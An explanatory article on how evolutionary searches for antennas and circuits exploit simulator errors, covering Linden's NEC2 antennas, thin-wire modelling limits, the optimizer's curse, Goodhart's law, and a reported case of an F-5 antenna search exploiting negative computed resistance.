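# Simulator exploitation and the reality gap in evolved circuit and antenna design

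## How circuits and antennas are evolved in a simulator

In evolutionary design, a computer program generates many candidate circuits or antennas, scores each one in a simulator, and makes new candidates by varying and combining the best. Such a program is called an evolutionary algorithm, a category that includes genetic algorithms and genetic programming. Engineers have used these algorithms to design wire antennas, filters and amplifiers since the 1990s, and an evolved antenna flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites.

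The search needs a score for each candidate design, but no theory of why the design works. A fitness function calculates this score from the design's simulated behaviour, as a proxy for how it will perform once built. A candidate can score well because the simulator models it inaccurately, and such a design performs worse than predicted when it is built and tested.

*2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* (Sloss and Gustafson, 2019) describes four elements common to evolutionary algorithms: a population of candidates, selection, replication and variation. Selection picks the more promising candidates, and replication makes new ones from them. Variation makes the new candidates differ from their parents, either by recombining parts of two parents or by random mutation.

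### One run, from wires to a score

In the MIT doctoral thesis *Automated Design and Optimization of Wire Antennas Using Genetic Algorithms*, Linden (1997) set out to find an antenna for ground equipment that communicates with satellites. The satellite might be anywhere more than 10° above the horizon, so the antenna had to work about equally well in all those directions.

Engineers measure "equally well" by gain. An antenna's gain in a given direction is the power it radiates that way relative to the power sent by an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. Gain is stated in decibels, where 3 dB is a factor of two and 10 dB a factor of ten. The unit is dBi when the comparison is with the ideal antenna, and dBic when that ideal antenna is also circularly polarized. In a circularly polarized wave, the electric field turns like a corkscrew as the wave travels. Linden needed circular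 polarization because, below about 3 GHz, the ionosphere rotates the plane of a linearly polarized wave, which can then arrive at right angles to the receiving antenna and go undetected.

The voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) also matters for nearly every antenna. It measures how much power reflects at the feed, the point where the cable meets the antenna. A VSWR of 1.0 is a perfect match. At 3.0, which Linden considers adequate for many low-power uses, a quarter of the power reflects back down the cable.

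Linden's antenna consists of seven straight wires joined end to end, starting at the feed. It is confined to a cube half a wavelength on a side, about 9 cm at the chosen frequency of 1600 MHz. Seven end points, one for each wire, fix its shape. Five bits encode each coordinate of an end point, which allows 32 positions along each axis. A complete antenna is therefore a string of 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 bits, and there are about 4 × 10³¹ such strings. The encoding does not favour symmetry or any other feature that an engineer would recognise as sensible.

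The run started with a population of 500. For each string, Linden's program wrote an input file for NEC2 (version 2 of the Numerical Electromagnetics Code), a public-domain simulator for wire antennas. The plain-text file has one line per wire, giving the number of short segments to divide it into, the coordinates of its two ends in metres, and its radius. In the seven-wire antenna that Linden later built, the first wire runs from (0, 0, 0) to (−0.0166, 0.0045, 0.0714) and has a radius of 1 mm. Further lines place a signal source at the feed, set the frequency, and put an infinite, perfectly conducting metal sheet under the antenna. NEC2 computes the current on every segment, then uses the currents to calculate the gain in each requested direction and the impedance at the feed, which is the ratio of voltage to current there. A short formula converts the impedance to the VSWR.

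The fitness function then reduced all of this to one number. Linden took the gain for a right-hand circularly polarized wave at steps of 5° across the sky, 1,188 directions in all, and computed

Score = Σ (gain in this direction − average gain)²

so that a perfectly even antenna would score zero and lower was better. A floor on the average gain penalised antennas that radiated evenly but hardly at all. VSWR did not enter the score.

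Better-scoring strings became parents. Crossover cuts two parent strings at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. Mutation flips occasional bits, at most 20 per generation in this run. The children replaced half the population, NEC2 simulated them, and the cycle repeated for 90 generations. The run produced a crooked wire 8.66 cm high with a score of about 330, which corresponds to a typical deviation of half a decibel from the average. Its computed gain varied by less than 4 dB between its best and worst directions.

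To find out how much the evolutionary search had contributed, Linden also simulated some 360,000 random seven-wire antennas. Their average score was about 22,000. Extrapolating from the distribution, he put the chance of drawing an acceptable antenna (a score of 800 or less) at about 1.6 in 10¹⁵, whereas the genetic algorithm needed around 9,000 simulations to find one. The extrapolation runs far beyond the data, so the exact figure is unreliable. A fairer comparison is with a cruder method that took the best random designs and improved them one small step at a time. It needed over 27,000 simulations, about three times as many as the genetic algorithm. Both methods end at designs that are extremely rare among all the possible ones.

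### The same loop for circuits

Circuit evolution differs from antenna evolution mainly in the simulator. The input is a netlist, a text file in which each line gives a component, the points in the circuit it connects to, and its value or size. SPICE, the standard family of circuit simulators, reads the netlist and solves for the operating point, the steady voltages and currents before any signal is applied. It can then compute the frequency response, which is how strongly the circuit passes signals of different frequencies, or the output over time.

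*SpiceMixer* (Uhlich, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) applies the antenna procedure almost directly to circuits by evolving the lines of the netlist. It starts with random netlists and gives each a fitness between −1 and 1, the average of several scores that each compare a simulated voltage, delay or power with its target. The parents come from the best netlists found so far; keeping 30 of them worked best. The program makes each new netlist in one of three equally likely ways: mixing two good netlists line by line, mixing a good one with a random one while keeping about 70% of the good one's lines, or merging pairs of components to make the circuit smaller. For simple logic gates, Uhlich and colleagues capped each run at roughly 25,000 simulations, the same order of effort as Linden's antennas took. *SPECS* (2026) uses another genetic algorithm to evolve connections and component values together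 in circuits that compute squares, cubes, square roots and cube roots.

### The reality gap and simulator exploitation

The terms for what goes wrong when designs are evolved in a simulator come from evolutionary robotics, where researchers evolve the control programs of robots. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey worked with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They built a simulation from careful measurements of the robot's motors and sensors, evolved controllers in it for avoiding obstacles and for seeking light, and loaded them onto the real robot. They varied the random noise in the simulated sensors and motors, using none, as much as they had measured on the real robot, or twice as much.

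Real behaviour matched simulated behaviour most closely when the simulator used the measured level of noise. On a ten-point scale of correspondence, obstacle avoiders averaged 8.0 with measured noise, 6.2 with none and 6.8 with double; light seekers averaged 7.8, 5.6 and 5.4. The evidence is thin, since each average covers five runs and Jakobi and colleagues scored them by eye. The individual failures are more instructive. One controller, evolved without noise, steered the simulated robot round the arena indefinitely by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned through exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off the circuit and, because the controller ignored the sensors on one side, ran into things. Too much noise also caused failures. One light seeker moved forward only when random jolts raised both of its light readings together, and on the real robot, where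 the jolts were smaller, it jittered from side to side and made little progress. The researchers concluded that wrong noise levels allow whole classes of behaviour that score highly in simulation and "necessarily fail to work in reality".

The reality gap is the difference between how a design performs in simulation and how it performs when built. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) reports ten runs that evolved walking gaits for a four-legged robot. The best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the real robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses "reality gap" only for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, and calls the resulting difference in a particular controller's score the "performance gap". This distinction is useful because a design that doesn't depend on the simulator's errors will transfer well even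 from a poor simulator. For a finished antenna or circuit, though, the difference in performance is what an engineer can measure, and the older, looser sense of "reality gap" covers it.

Simulator exploitation is narrower than the reality gap. It occurs when a search selects designs whose high scores depend on an error in the simulator. The search has no intent and keeps whatever scores well, though writers often say that evolution "cheats" or "takes advantage". *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) describes evolution as fitting a robot closely to its simulator, including whatever the simulator gets wrong. A reality gap alone does not establish exploitation, which depends on whether the winning design would still have beaten its rivals in a correct simulator.

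Some circuits are evolved on physical hardware instead of in a simulator. In work discussed by Jakobi and colleagues, the electronics engineer Adrian Thompson evolved robot controllers this way, simulating only the robot's sonar and surroundings. A search that scores physical circuits exploits real physical effects, though these may be specific to one chip or one temperature. From here on, the subject is designs scored in software, whose scores may depend on effects that exist only in the program.

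### Four ways a simulated winner can disappoint

An evolved design can violate the assumptions behind a simulator's equations. Linden encountered this problem with Yagi antennas, which are rows of parallel rods like those of a rooftop television aerial. In simulation, a small antenna can show a very high gain by building up strong electric and magnetic fields close to its wires, a condition called supergain. If the model treats the wires as perfect conductors, those fields lose no energy to resistance. Real metal has resistance, which makes such fields impossible past a certain point. When Linden optimized for gain, the search produced antennas with extraordinarily low impedances. He believed they were in supergain and impossible to achieve, and he added VSWR to the fitness function partly to exclude them. He based this judgement on theory, and supergain alone doesn't prove that a simulated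 result is wrong. One Yagi that Linden built and measured had a gain of about 17 dB, well above the roughly 10 dB at which supergain begins for an antenna of its length, according to the usual formula.

In other cases the equations are adequate but the numerical method for solving them fails. The plainest example is again a robot, a simulated walker made of several bodies held together by joints that the solver has to enforce at every time step. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, write that evolved robots commonly "explode", meaning that the joint constraint breaks and the main body shoots off at high speed. If fitness is distance travelled, a robot that explodes scores higher than one that walks. Real physics doesn't allow this motion, and a more stable solver would remove the advantage.

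These two failures are simulator exploitation in the strict sense, because an error produced the winner's score. The case is different when the simulator is sound but the simulated surroundings are idealized. Linden's seven-wire antenna stood over an infinite metal sheet in NEC2 and over a plate 1.2 m square in the test chamber. Its gain varied across the sky by about 6 dB when measured and about 4 dB when simulated. Linden attributed most of the difference to reflections from the edges of the plate. He supported this with a second simulation that included a finite plate and put the ripples in nearly the right places. He had knowingly accepted the simplification because the infinite sheet took a few seconds to simulate and the finite plate took more than 24 hours. Every candidate in the run was simulated over the same ideal sheet, and the edges of a real plate would have disturbed the others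 too, so there is no reason to think that this antenna won because of the simplification.

The line between idealization and exploitation can shift. A noise-free arena is also an idealization, and the Khepera robot that needed exact right angles owed its whole score to it. When a winning design depends on an idealization this way, the search has taken the model outside its valid range, and the case counts as exploitation.

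Finally, the fitness function may omit something the engineer wanted, even when the simulator is accurate. Linden's first Yagi runs rewarded gain and a low VSWR at a single frequency, 432 MHz. One winning design had a computed gain of 17.6 dBi, against 17.0 for a conventional Yagi of the same length. At 440 MHz, less than 2% higher, its gain fell to 6.4 dBi and its VSWR rose to 18, which means that about four fifths of the power came back down the cable. The conventional antenna barely changed. The evolved Yagi also radiated more strongly backwards, at 13 dB below its main beam compared with 22 dB for the conventional one. NEC2 had predicted all of this, and when Linden measured quarter-size models, the evolved antenna did have the higher peak gain, by 0.8 dB, and its gain did fall sharply at the upper frequencies.

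A better simulator would not have fixed this problem. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that sorts the reality gap in robotics by its sources, attributes a similar fault to the objective, in which episodes count as successes in simulation but fail in reality. It recommends redefining success. Linden did much the same by adding one term to the objective for backward radiation and another for stray beams to the sides. The best new design of the same length kept a gain of 17.4 dBi, with backward radiation 25 dB below the main beam.

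## Why selection favours the simulator's errors

A design can score highly because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it. An algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring designs therefore selects partly for overestimates, even when the simulator is right on average. The harm depends mostly on the size of the rarest errors.

### Choosing the best of many imperfect scores

Suppose that each candidate's score is a sum of two numbers:

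score = true quality + simulator error

True quality is how well a design would perform if built, scaled so that the candidates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator's error has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The two are independent and normally distributed, and every candidate is a fresh random draw. This last assumption fits random search better than evolution, where children resemble their parents, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

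The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 and a standard deviation of √1.25 ≈ 1.118. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best of 100 designs scores about 1.118 × 2.51 ≈ 2.8. Error contributes 0.25 of the 1.25 variance, or one fifth. Because the distributions are normal, error also makes up one fifth of any given score on average. The winner's 2.8 is therefore about 0.56 error and 2.2 true quality.

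With 10,000 designs, the largest standard normal draw averages 3.85. The winner scores about 4.3 in simulation, of which 0.86 is error and 3.4 is true quality. The larger search widens the gap between predicted and actual performance, but it also finds a better design.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when decision analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, that option will fall short of its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three options of equal true value, the expected shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates, and it rises to 1.54 with ten options.

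The shortfall is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one then wins more often, but it shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, that paper gave a shortfall of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) raised this to 0.54 in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, after a reader's comment led them to an error in their simulation.

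The optimizer's curse doesn't require normal distributions or independent errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's. The winner's overestimate must therefore be at least as large as the truly best option's. If the estimates are unbiased, the truly best option's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's must average at least zero.

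Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation by Bayes' rule. In the example above, that means multiplying every score by 0.8, which removes the expected disappointment. The same design still wins, because every score shrinks in the same proportion. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, likewise separates picking the best option from estimating how good the chosen option is, and finds that the right correction depends on the goal.

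### A rare error large enough to win

Now let one design in 1,000 carry an extra error of +10, whatever its true quality. Everything else stays the same.

The chance that none of 100 candidates is faulty is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, and when none is, the winner's true quality averages 2.24 as before. In nearly all the other runs, exactly one candidate is faulty. It scores around 10, far above the best sound design, so it wins whatever its true quality, which averages 0. Across all runs, the winner's true quality therefore averages about 0.905 × 2.24 ≈ 2.0.

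Among 10,000 candidates, about ten are faulty, and the chance that none is faulty is about 1 in 22,000. The winner is almost surely the highest-scoring faulty design. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54. Multiplying by 1.118 for the spread of scores, and by 0.8 for the share of the score that is true quality, gives a true quality near 1.4, which is lower than that of the design found with a hundredth as much search.

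The table extends the calculation. Its last column accounts for run-to-run variation in the number of faulty designs, so the figure for 10,000 is slightly below 1.4.

| Designs tried | Winner's score, no faults | Error in that score | True quality, no faults | True quality, 1 in 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.72 | 2.90 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 0.86 | 3.44 | 1.35 |
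| 100,000 | 4.90 | 0.98 | 3.92 | 2.24 |

When the simulator has faults, the true quality of the winning design falls and then recovers as the search grows. At 1,000 designs, the winner is often the only faulty candidate, so it is no better than a random pick. At 100,000, the search chooses among about 100 faulty designs, so the winner is as good as the best of 100 sound ones, and the other 99,900 simulations do not improve the result.

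The recovery happens because every faulty design has the same extra error. If the extra errors varied widely, the search would select mainly for the largest error, and true quality might never recover. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly larger errors become rare. For some tails, pushing the measure further is useless for the real goal, and for others it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that error and quality are independent. They found that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but they also constructed a case with heavy-tailed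 error in which optimizing further makes the result worse.

Selection can favour errors even when their distribution has light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on the learned reward models used to train AI systems, gives an example in which only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have any error. Their errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Almost all extreme scores then come from these middling candidates, because large errors among them are far more common than truly exceptional candidates.

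These results also describe optimization without limit, whereas an engineer can run only a limited number of simulations. The +10 fault is independent of quality and has a light tail, so true quality does keep rising with unlimited search. But an engineer with 10,000 simulations would have done better to stop at 100.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes "regressional" Goodhart, the ordinary disappointment from an imperfect proxy, from "extremal" Goodhart, where optimization leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Weak optimization, such as a short search, may not reveal the extremal kind at all. In the example, nine in ten runs with 100 candidates contain no faulty design, so an engineer who checked the winners of a few such runs could easily conclude that the simulator was sound.

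An analyst using Bayes' rule would catch the fault if they had allowed for it, since a score of 11 is far more likely to come from a faulty design than from a superb one. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get the necessary probability distributions from somewhere. An engineer who doesn't know about a particular fault in a simulator will not have included it in them.

### When a correct ranking is enough

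Linden argued that in most cases a genetic algorithm needs only an accurate ranking of the designs, so a simulator with poor absolute accuracy will often suffice if it separates good performers from poor ones. This matters because a run takes thousands of simulations. For engineers whose simulations take longer than a minute, Linden's suggestions included using a faster but less accurate simulator, and he thought they could usually divide the structure into coarser pieces.

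Selection favours a simulator's errors only when they differ between designs. If a simulator reads 2 dB high for every antenna, comparisons between antennas do not change. Smith and Winkler consider two options of equal value, whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the option with the higher estimate is, on average, worse than estimated. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so selection adds no bias.

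Some of Linden's measurements fit this case. In one vertical slice through the pattern of a crooked-wire antenna, gain varied by about 5 dB when measured and about 1 dB when simulated over the infinite metal sheet. The absolute error was large, but it came from a simplification that applied to every candidate. The simulator also ranked the evolved high-gain Yagi above the conventional one, and measurement confirmed the order, but one correctly ordered pair is weak evidence that a ranking of thousands is correct.

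The argument fails when the error depends on the design, and this can happen even when nearly all of the ranking is correct. In the example with the +10 fault, the fault can change the order only of pairs that contain one faulty and one sound design, which are about 0.2% of all pairs. Yet with 10,000 candidates, the top design is almost always faulty. A search for the best design depends on the ranking being right at the top, which is where selection brings the largest overestimates.

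Linden supported his argument by noting that genetic algorithms work well under noisy conditions, but that tolerance doesn't extend to a simulator's systematic errors. *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (Jin and Branke, 2005) explains the difference. Noise changes from one evaluation to the next, so averaging *n* evaluations cuts its standard deviation by a factor of √*n*. A large population does some of this averaging by itself because it contains many similar designs. An approximate model's error is the same every time, so repeating the evaluation doesn't reduce it. Jin and Branke are discussing fast statistical models that stand in for a slow simulation, but NEC2 also gives the same wrong answer each time it reads the same file. Similar designs don't help either if they share the feature that the simulator gets wrong.

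Evidence from approximate fitness models suggests that the problem is common. Jin (2005) reports in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* that an evolutionary algorithm that scores designs with an approximate model is very likely to converge to a "false optimum", a peak that exists in the model but not in the function it approximates. This can happen even when the model fits its training data very well, and Jin considers it more harmful than lower accuracy. In a comparison of several ways to choose new data for such a model, the best was to re-evaluate the model's highest-ranked designs with the original function. False optima may be much rarer in a physics simulator, since it is not a curve fitted to a few hundred points, but the arithmetic above shows that selection can favour them even when they are rare.

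Linden also warned that when the encoding is poor, a genetic algorithm may violate the simulator's assumptions and produce high-scoring designs that could not work in reality. His ranking argument is best read as applying only to designs that satisfy those assumptions.

### Why free-form search reaches untested cases

Human designers mostly stay where the simulator's assumptions hold, without having to try. According to Linden, antenna engineers usually adjust the dimensions of an existing configuration. When they invent something, they combine parts of known designs or start from theoretical equations, which become unmanageable for all but simple structures. Their designs are often symmetrical, and nearly all look as if they should work.

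People test simulators on the same stock of designs. To support his use of NEC2, Linden listed eleven papers that had compared it with measurements, theory or other simulators. The structures they covered included dipoles, loops, wire biconical antennas, antennas on ships and helicopters, and a power distribution line. Good agreement on these is much stronger evidence about similar structures than about seven wires joined at arbitrary angles, so Linden's own measurements of the crooked-wire antennas mattered.

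Testing the simulator on random crooked wires would not have shown whether it was accurate for evolved ones. About 95% of Linden's 360,000 random designs scored between 8,300 and 57,000 (lower is better), and only 53 scored below 4,000. The evolved antenna he built scored about 330, and a later run of 24,879 simulations, which encoded the coordinates as real numbers instead of bits, reached 185. These evolved designs lie far outside what a random sample would contain, so the simulator could be accurate across the whole sample and still be wrong about them. They also varied so much that Linden never found two that looked alike, so checking one winner gives limited assurance about the next.

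A rare simulator fault is more dangerous in evolutionary search than in random search. In random search, finding one design that triggers the fault does not make finding another more likely. In a genetic algorithm, such a design becomes a parent if the error gives it a high score, and many of its children inherit the feature that caused the error. Mutation and crossover can then enlarge the error. Even if the fault affects only one random design in a million, designs that trigger it could take over a population within a few generations of the first one appearing, provided that the feature survives crossover.

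The same process can affect human designers. Linden observed that engineers who tinker with a design in a simulator, without working through the underlying physics, can develop "folklore" about which changes have which effects. Like an evolutionary algorithm, these engineers keep whatever scores well. But they try far fewer designs, and they usually have some idea of why a design should work, which gives them reason to distrust a score that looks too good.

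## Where thin-wire antenna simulators fail and what evolved designs do there

*Numerical Electromagnetics Code (NEC)* (Burke and Poggio, 1981) describes a program for modeling antennas and other metal structures. NEC is accurate for many wire antennas, and its failures usually come from one of a few known simplifications in how it represents a wire. An engineer who knows these simplifications can often tell from an antenna's shape that its score is unreliable. The program's output is a less useful guide, because NEC will calculate a gain for almost any set of wires, including many for which the calculation is invalid.

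### From currents to gain

An antenna radiates because of the currents in its metal, so NEC has to find the current at every point along the wires. It uses the fact that the electric field along the surface of a perfect conductor is zero. The transmitter applies a field at the feed, the currents produce a field of their own, and along the metal the two must cancel. Pitzer (2006), in *A Platform for Antenna Optimization with Numerical Electromagnetics Code*, a master's thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, writes this condition for a straight wire as

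−∫ I(z′) K(z, z′) dz′ = E(z)

Here I(z′) is the unknown current at position z′, and E(z) is the applied field at z. The kernel K(z, z′) determines how much a current at z′ contributes to the field at z. This is an integral equation because the unknown current is inside the integral. The current at each point depends on the current everywhere else.

The method of moments turns the integral equation into ordinary algebra. The program cuts the wires into N short segments and assumes a simple form for the current on each, leaving only its size unknown. In Pitzer's simplest version, the current is constant along a segment. NEC2 and NEC4 use sinusoidal curves, while their successor NEC-5 uses straight lines, according to its manual from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020). NEC2 then requires the fields to cancel at one point on each segment, its centre. That gives one equation per segment:

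f(m,1) I₁ + f(m,2) I₂ + … + f(m,N) I_N = E(m), for m = 1 to N

The coefficient f(m,n) is the field that a unit of current on segment n produces at the centre of segment m, with the sign reversed as in the integral equation. An antenna with 100 segments has 10,000 of these coefficients, which form a matrix. The applied field E(m) is zero on every segment except the one containing the source. Solving the equations gives all the currents at once. According to Linden, the running time grows with the square of the number of segments, so anyone running thousands of simulations has a reason to use few segments.

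The program calculates both the impedance and the gain from the currents. To find the radiation in a given direction, it adds the contributions of all the segments, allowing for the different distances the waves travel. It then compares the result with the antenna's input power to get the gain.

The simulator also calculates the input power from the feed current. If the source supplies a peak voltage of 1 V and the current is in phase with it and peaks at 20 mA, the resistance is 50 Ω and the input power is ½ × 1 × 0.02 = 0.01 W. An error in the feed current therefore affects both the impedance and the gain in every direction.

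### What the thin-wire approximation leaves out

Current flows over the whole surface of a wire, so an exact kernel would have to add up the fields from all of it. *Structure Modeling Guidelines*, a chapter of the NEC2 user's guide, explains that the program's standard kernel replaces the surface current with a filament along the wire's axis. A more accurate option, the extended kernel, assumes that the current is spread evenly around the surface and approximates its field by the first two terms of a series. The first term is the filament's field, and the second corrects for the wire's thickness.

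Both kernels include only current that flows along the wire, and both treat that current as equally strong on all sides. This is reasonable when the wire's circumference is much smaller than the wavelength and nothing nearby makes the current stronger on one side.

The wire must also be thin relative to the segments the program divides it into. A filament and a tube of current produce nearly the same field many radii away, but different fields close up. The program checks the field at the centre of each segment. On a long segment, most of the current is many radii from that point. If the segment is only about as long as the wire is thick, all of its current is close to that point, and the filament is a poor substitute for the tube. According to the guidelines, segments too short for their radius can produce spurious oscillations in the computed current near free wire ends and sources.

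Finer segmentation improves the result only up to a point. Pitzer writes that accuracy grows with the number of segments, which is true of the algebra, but Linden warns that too many segments will violate the thin-wire approximation and make the simulation less accurate.

### The rules for a valid model

An appendix to Linden's thesis lists validity rules he compiled from the literature. A segment should be no longer than a tenth of a wavelength, because the current changes along the wire over distances set by the wavelength, and the simple curve assumed on each segment has to match it. Segments of a fifth of a wavelength may be adequate on long, smooth stretches, but under the guidelines, critical regions of an antenna may need segments of a twentieth or less.

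Linden's lower limit on the ratio of segment length to wire radius is 2 for 1% accuracy and 0.5 for reasonable results. According to *Structure Modeling Guidelines*, those figures apply only to the extended kernel, and the standard kernel needs ratios of about 8 and 2. *Within the Lines*, a guide to NEC-2's limits, also sets the minimum segment length for errors below 1% at four wire diameters, or eight radii. Linden's figures may well have suited his own runs, because his sample input file switches on the extended kernel, although he labelled that line as the simplest approximation. But NEC-2 always uses the standard kernel at bends, and an evolved crooked wire may have a bend every few segments.

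The antenna on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites shows how little room these rules can leave. At 8.47 GHz the wavelength is 3.54 cm. For a wire with a radius of 0.32 mm, the limits are:

| Rule for segment length | Limit for this wire |
|---|---|
| At most 1/10 wavelength in general | 3.5 mm |
| At most 1/20 wavelength in critical regions | 1.8 mm |
| At least 8 radii: standard kernel, 1% error | 2.6 mm |
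| At least 2 radii: extended kernel, 1% error; standard kernel, reasonable results | 0.64 mm |
| At least 0.5 radius: extended kernel, reasonable results | 0.16 mm |

Under Linden's 1% rule, segments between 0.64 and 3.5 mm long are acceptable. With the standard kernel, the range for 1% accuracy shrinks to 2.6–3.5 mm. If a bend also counts as a critical region, the maximum length there is 1.8 mm, which is below the 2.6 mm minimum, so no length works. An engineer therefore can't expect 1% accuracy at the bends of such an antenna, however the program divides the wire. The simulation can still be useful, because the 1% refers to a segment's field at its own surface and, according to the guidelines, errors in the final currents tend to be smaller.

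The same wire thickness causes fewer problems at lower frequencies. Linden's seven-wire antenna for 1600 MHz had a wire radius of 1 mm and segments about 12 mm long. The segments were about twelve times as long as the radius and less than a fifteenth of the wavelength, well within both limits.

Wires can connect only at the ends of segments. The program treats two segments as connected if their ends are closer than about a thousandth of the shortest segment's length. If two wires cross anywhere else, no current can pass between them in the simulation, although it could in the built antenna, where the metal would touch. The error becomes severe if the centre of one segment lies inside another, because the program then calculates the field at a point where the filament model does not apply.

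Parallel wires that are close together should have identical, aligned segments. The program enforces the field condition only at segment centres, and the field near a wire changes over distances about as short as the gap. If the segments are misaligned, those centres sample the neighbouring wire's field at unrepresentative places. *Notes on antenna simulation using NEC-2* (2012), a guide from the Spanish amateur radio union URE, also advises keeping such wires several diameters apart. Wires closer than that push each other's current to one side, which neither kernel can represent.

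Impedance is harder to calculate accurately than the radiation pattern because it depends on the current at a single place, the feed. The pattern sums contributions from the whole antenna, so a local error affects it less. In his list, Linden therefore recommends particular care near the source.

### What lies beyond the rules

A genetic algorithm that places end points freely will often produce wires that pass through one another. Wires whose axes pass close together without meeting are also a problem. Two wires of radius 0.32 mm touch when their axes are 0.64 mm apart, but with 3 mm segments, NEC2 would connect them only if two segment ends came within about 0.003 mm of each other. Between those distances, the built antenna has an electrical connection that the simulated one lacks.

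Sharp bends can put segments inside each other even when the wires are properly joined. NEC2 accepts any angle between two wires, but according to *Structure Modeling Guidelines*, the results are meaningless when segments overlap in this way. Even without overlap, the computed current near the joint may be unreliable, though it can still be accurate farther away.

The seven-wire antenna that Linden built is a borderline example. Its fourth and fifth wires meet at an angle of about 10°, and the encoding allowed smaller angles. His coordinates place the centres of the segments on either side of that bend about 1.0 mm from the axis of the other wire, roughly equal to the wires' 1 mm radius. The measured pattern still agreed reasonably well with the simulated one, apart from the effect of the metal plate underneath, so being this close to the limit did not spoil the design.

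Very short pieces of wire between two bends also cause problems. Every straight piece needs at least one segment, so a piece 0.3 mm long becomes a segment shorter than the wire's radius in the satellite example, and it connects to much longer segments. Beezley (1994), in *AO Antenna Optimizer*, the manual for an optimizer based on NEC's simpler relative MININEC, warns of gross errors at such connections and recommends keeping the length ratio below about two. URE lists a looser limit of five for one NEC-2 program.

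Such errors can produce false gain. Suppose an antenna really takes in 0.01 W, but a numerical error reduces the in-phase feed current from 20 mA to 2 mA and leaves the calculated radiation unchanged. The computed input power falls to 0.001 W, so the computed gain rises by 10 dB in every direction. The computed resistance also rises from 50 Ω to 500 Ω, which a fitness function that includes VSWR would penalize. An error that exaggerates the currents elsewhere on the antenna can raise the gain without a telltale change in the impedance.

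A simulator can get an antenna's gain wrong but the shape of its radiation pattern right, because multiplying the gain in every direction by the same factor doesn't change the pattern's shape. Linden observed this in simulations of wires that crossed in the wrong places. The simulations could show no gain or falsely high gain, but the directivity, which compares each direction with the radiated power instead of the input power, was often still correct.

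Whether a search benefits from false gain depends on the fitness function. Linden's score for crooked-wire antennas measured the unevenness of gain across directions, so adding 10 dB in every direction would not change it. The score also set a minimum average gain, but the error would help only designs that would otherwise fall below that minimum. In a search that maximizes gain, the same error would raise a design's score by the full 10 dB.

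If the numerical error pushes the in-step current below zero, the computed input resistance becomes negative. This would mean the antenna was feeding power to the transmitter, which an unpowered structure cannot do. Beezley calls a negative resistance "a sure sign of improper segmentation" in a model with one source. With several sources it can be correct, because power from one may flow into another. According to URE, NEC-2 can falsely give zero or negative resistance for loops less than a twentieth of a wavelength in circumference.

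### Cases in which a search went there

There are few documented cases of an antenna search exploiting errors in NEC. Designers have reported a few suspicious or plainly impossible results, but none of them built a design whose score came from such an error and measured how far it fell short of the simulation.

The clearest account of exploitation is a remark in *Evolutionary Algorithm Designed Broadband Plate Antenna for F-5 Vertical Stabilizer*, a paper on an antenna for the tail fin of a military jet. The antenna, a flat metal plate no more than 70 cm wide and about 25 cm tall, had to keep its VSWR at or below 2.5 from 108 to 400 MHz. NEC cannot represent a solid plate with wires alone, so the designer simulated its outline as ten connected wires, with few segments in each to save time. For some outlines, NEC calculated a negative resistance and therefore a negative VSWR. The paper reports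 that the program "would quickly exploit" this, because the search was minimizing VSWR.

The formula for VSWR shows how large the reward could be. It first computes a reflection coefficient Γ from the antenna's impedance Z and the cable's 50 Ω, and then the VSWR:

Γ = (Z − 50) / (Z + 50), VSWR = (1 + |Γ|) / (1 − |Γ|)

For a real antenna, |Γ| is at most 1, because the antenna can't reflect more power than it receives, and the VSWR is never below 1. But if the simulator returns a resistance of −0.1 Ω, |Γ| is about 1.004 and the VSWR is about −500. The fitness function added up the VSWR at 60 frequencies, from 105 to 400 MHz in steps of 5 MHz, and counted those above 250 MHz three times. Lower scores were better, and a perfect antenna would have scored 120. A single false value of −500 would bring the total below zero for any reasonably good antenna, and the score would improve further as the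 negative resistance approached zero.

The designer blocked this by giving any antenna with negative resistance the same high VSWR as a failed simulation. The winning evolved plate was cut from aluminium and tested on a grounded F-5, where its highest VSWR was just over 2. This measurement shows that the final design worked, but it is not evidence about the designs that the block removed, which the paper does not describe. The exploitation is therefore reported only in passing, though by the person who saw it.

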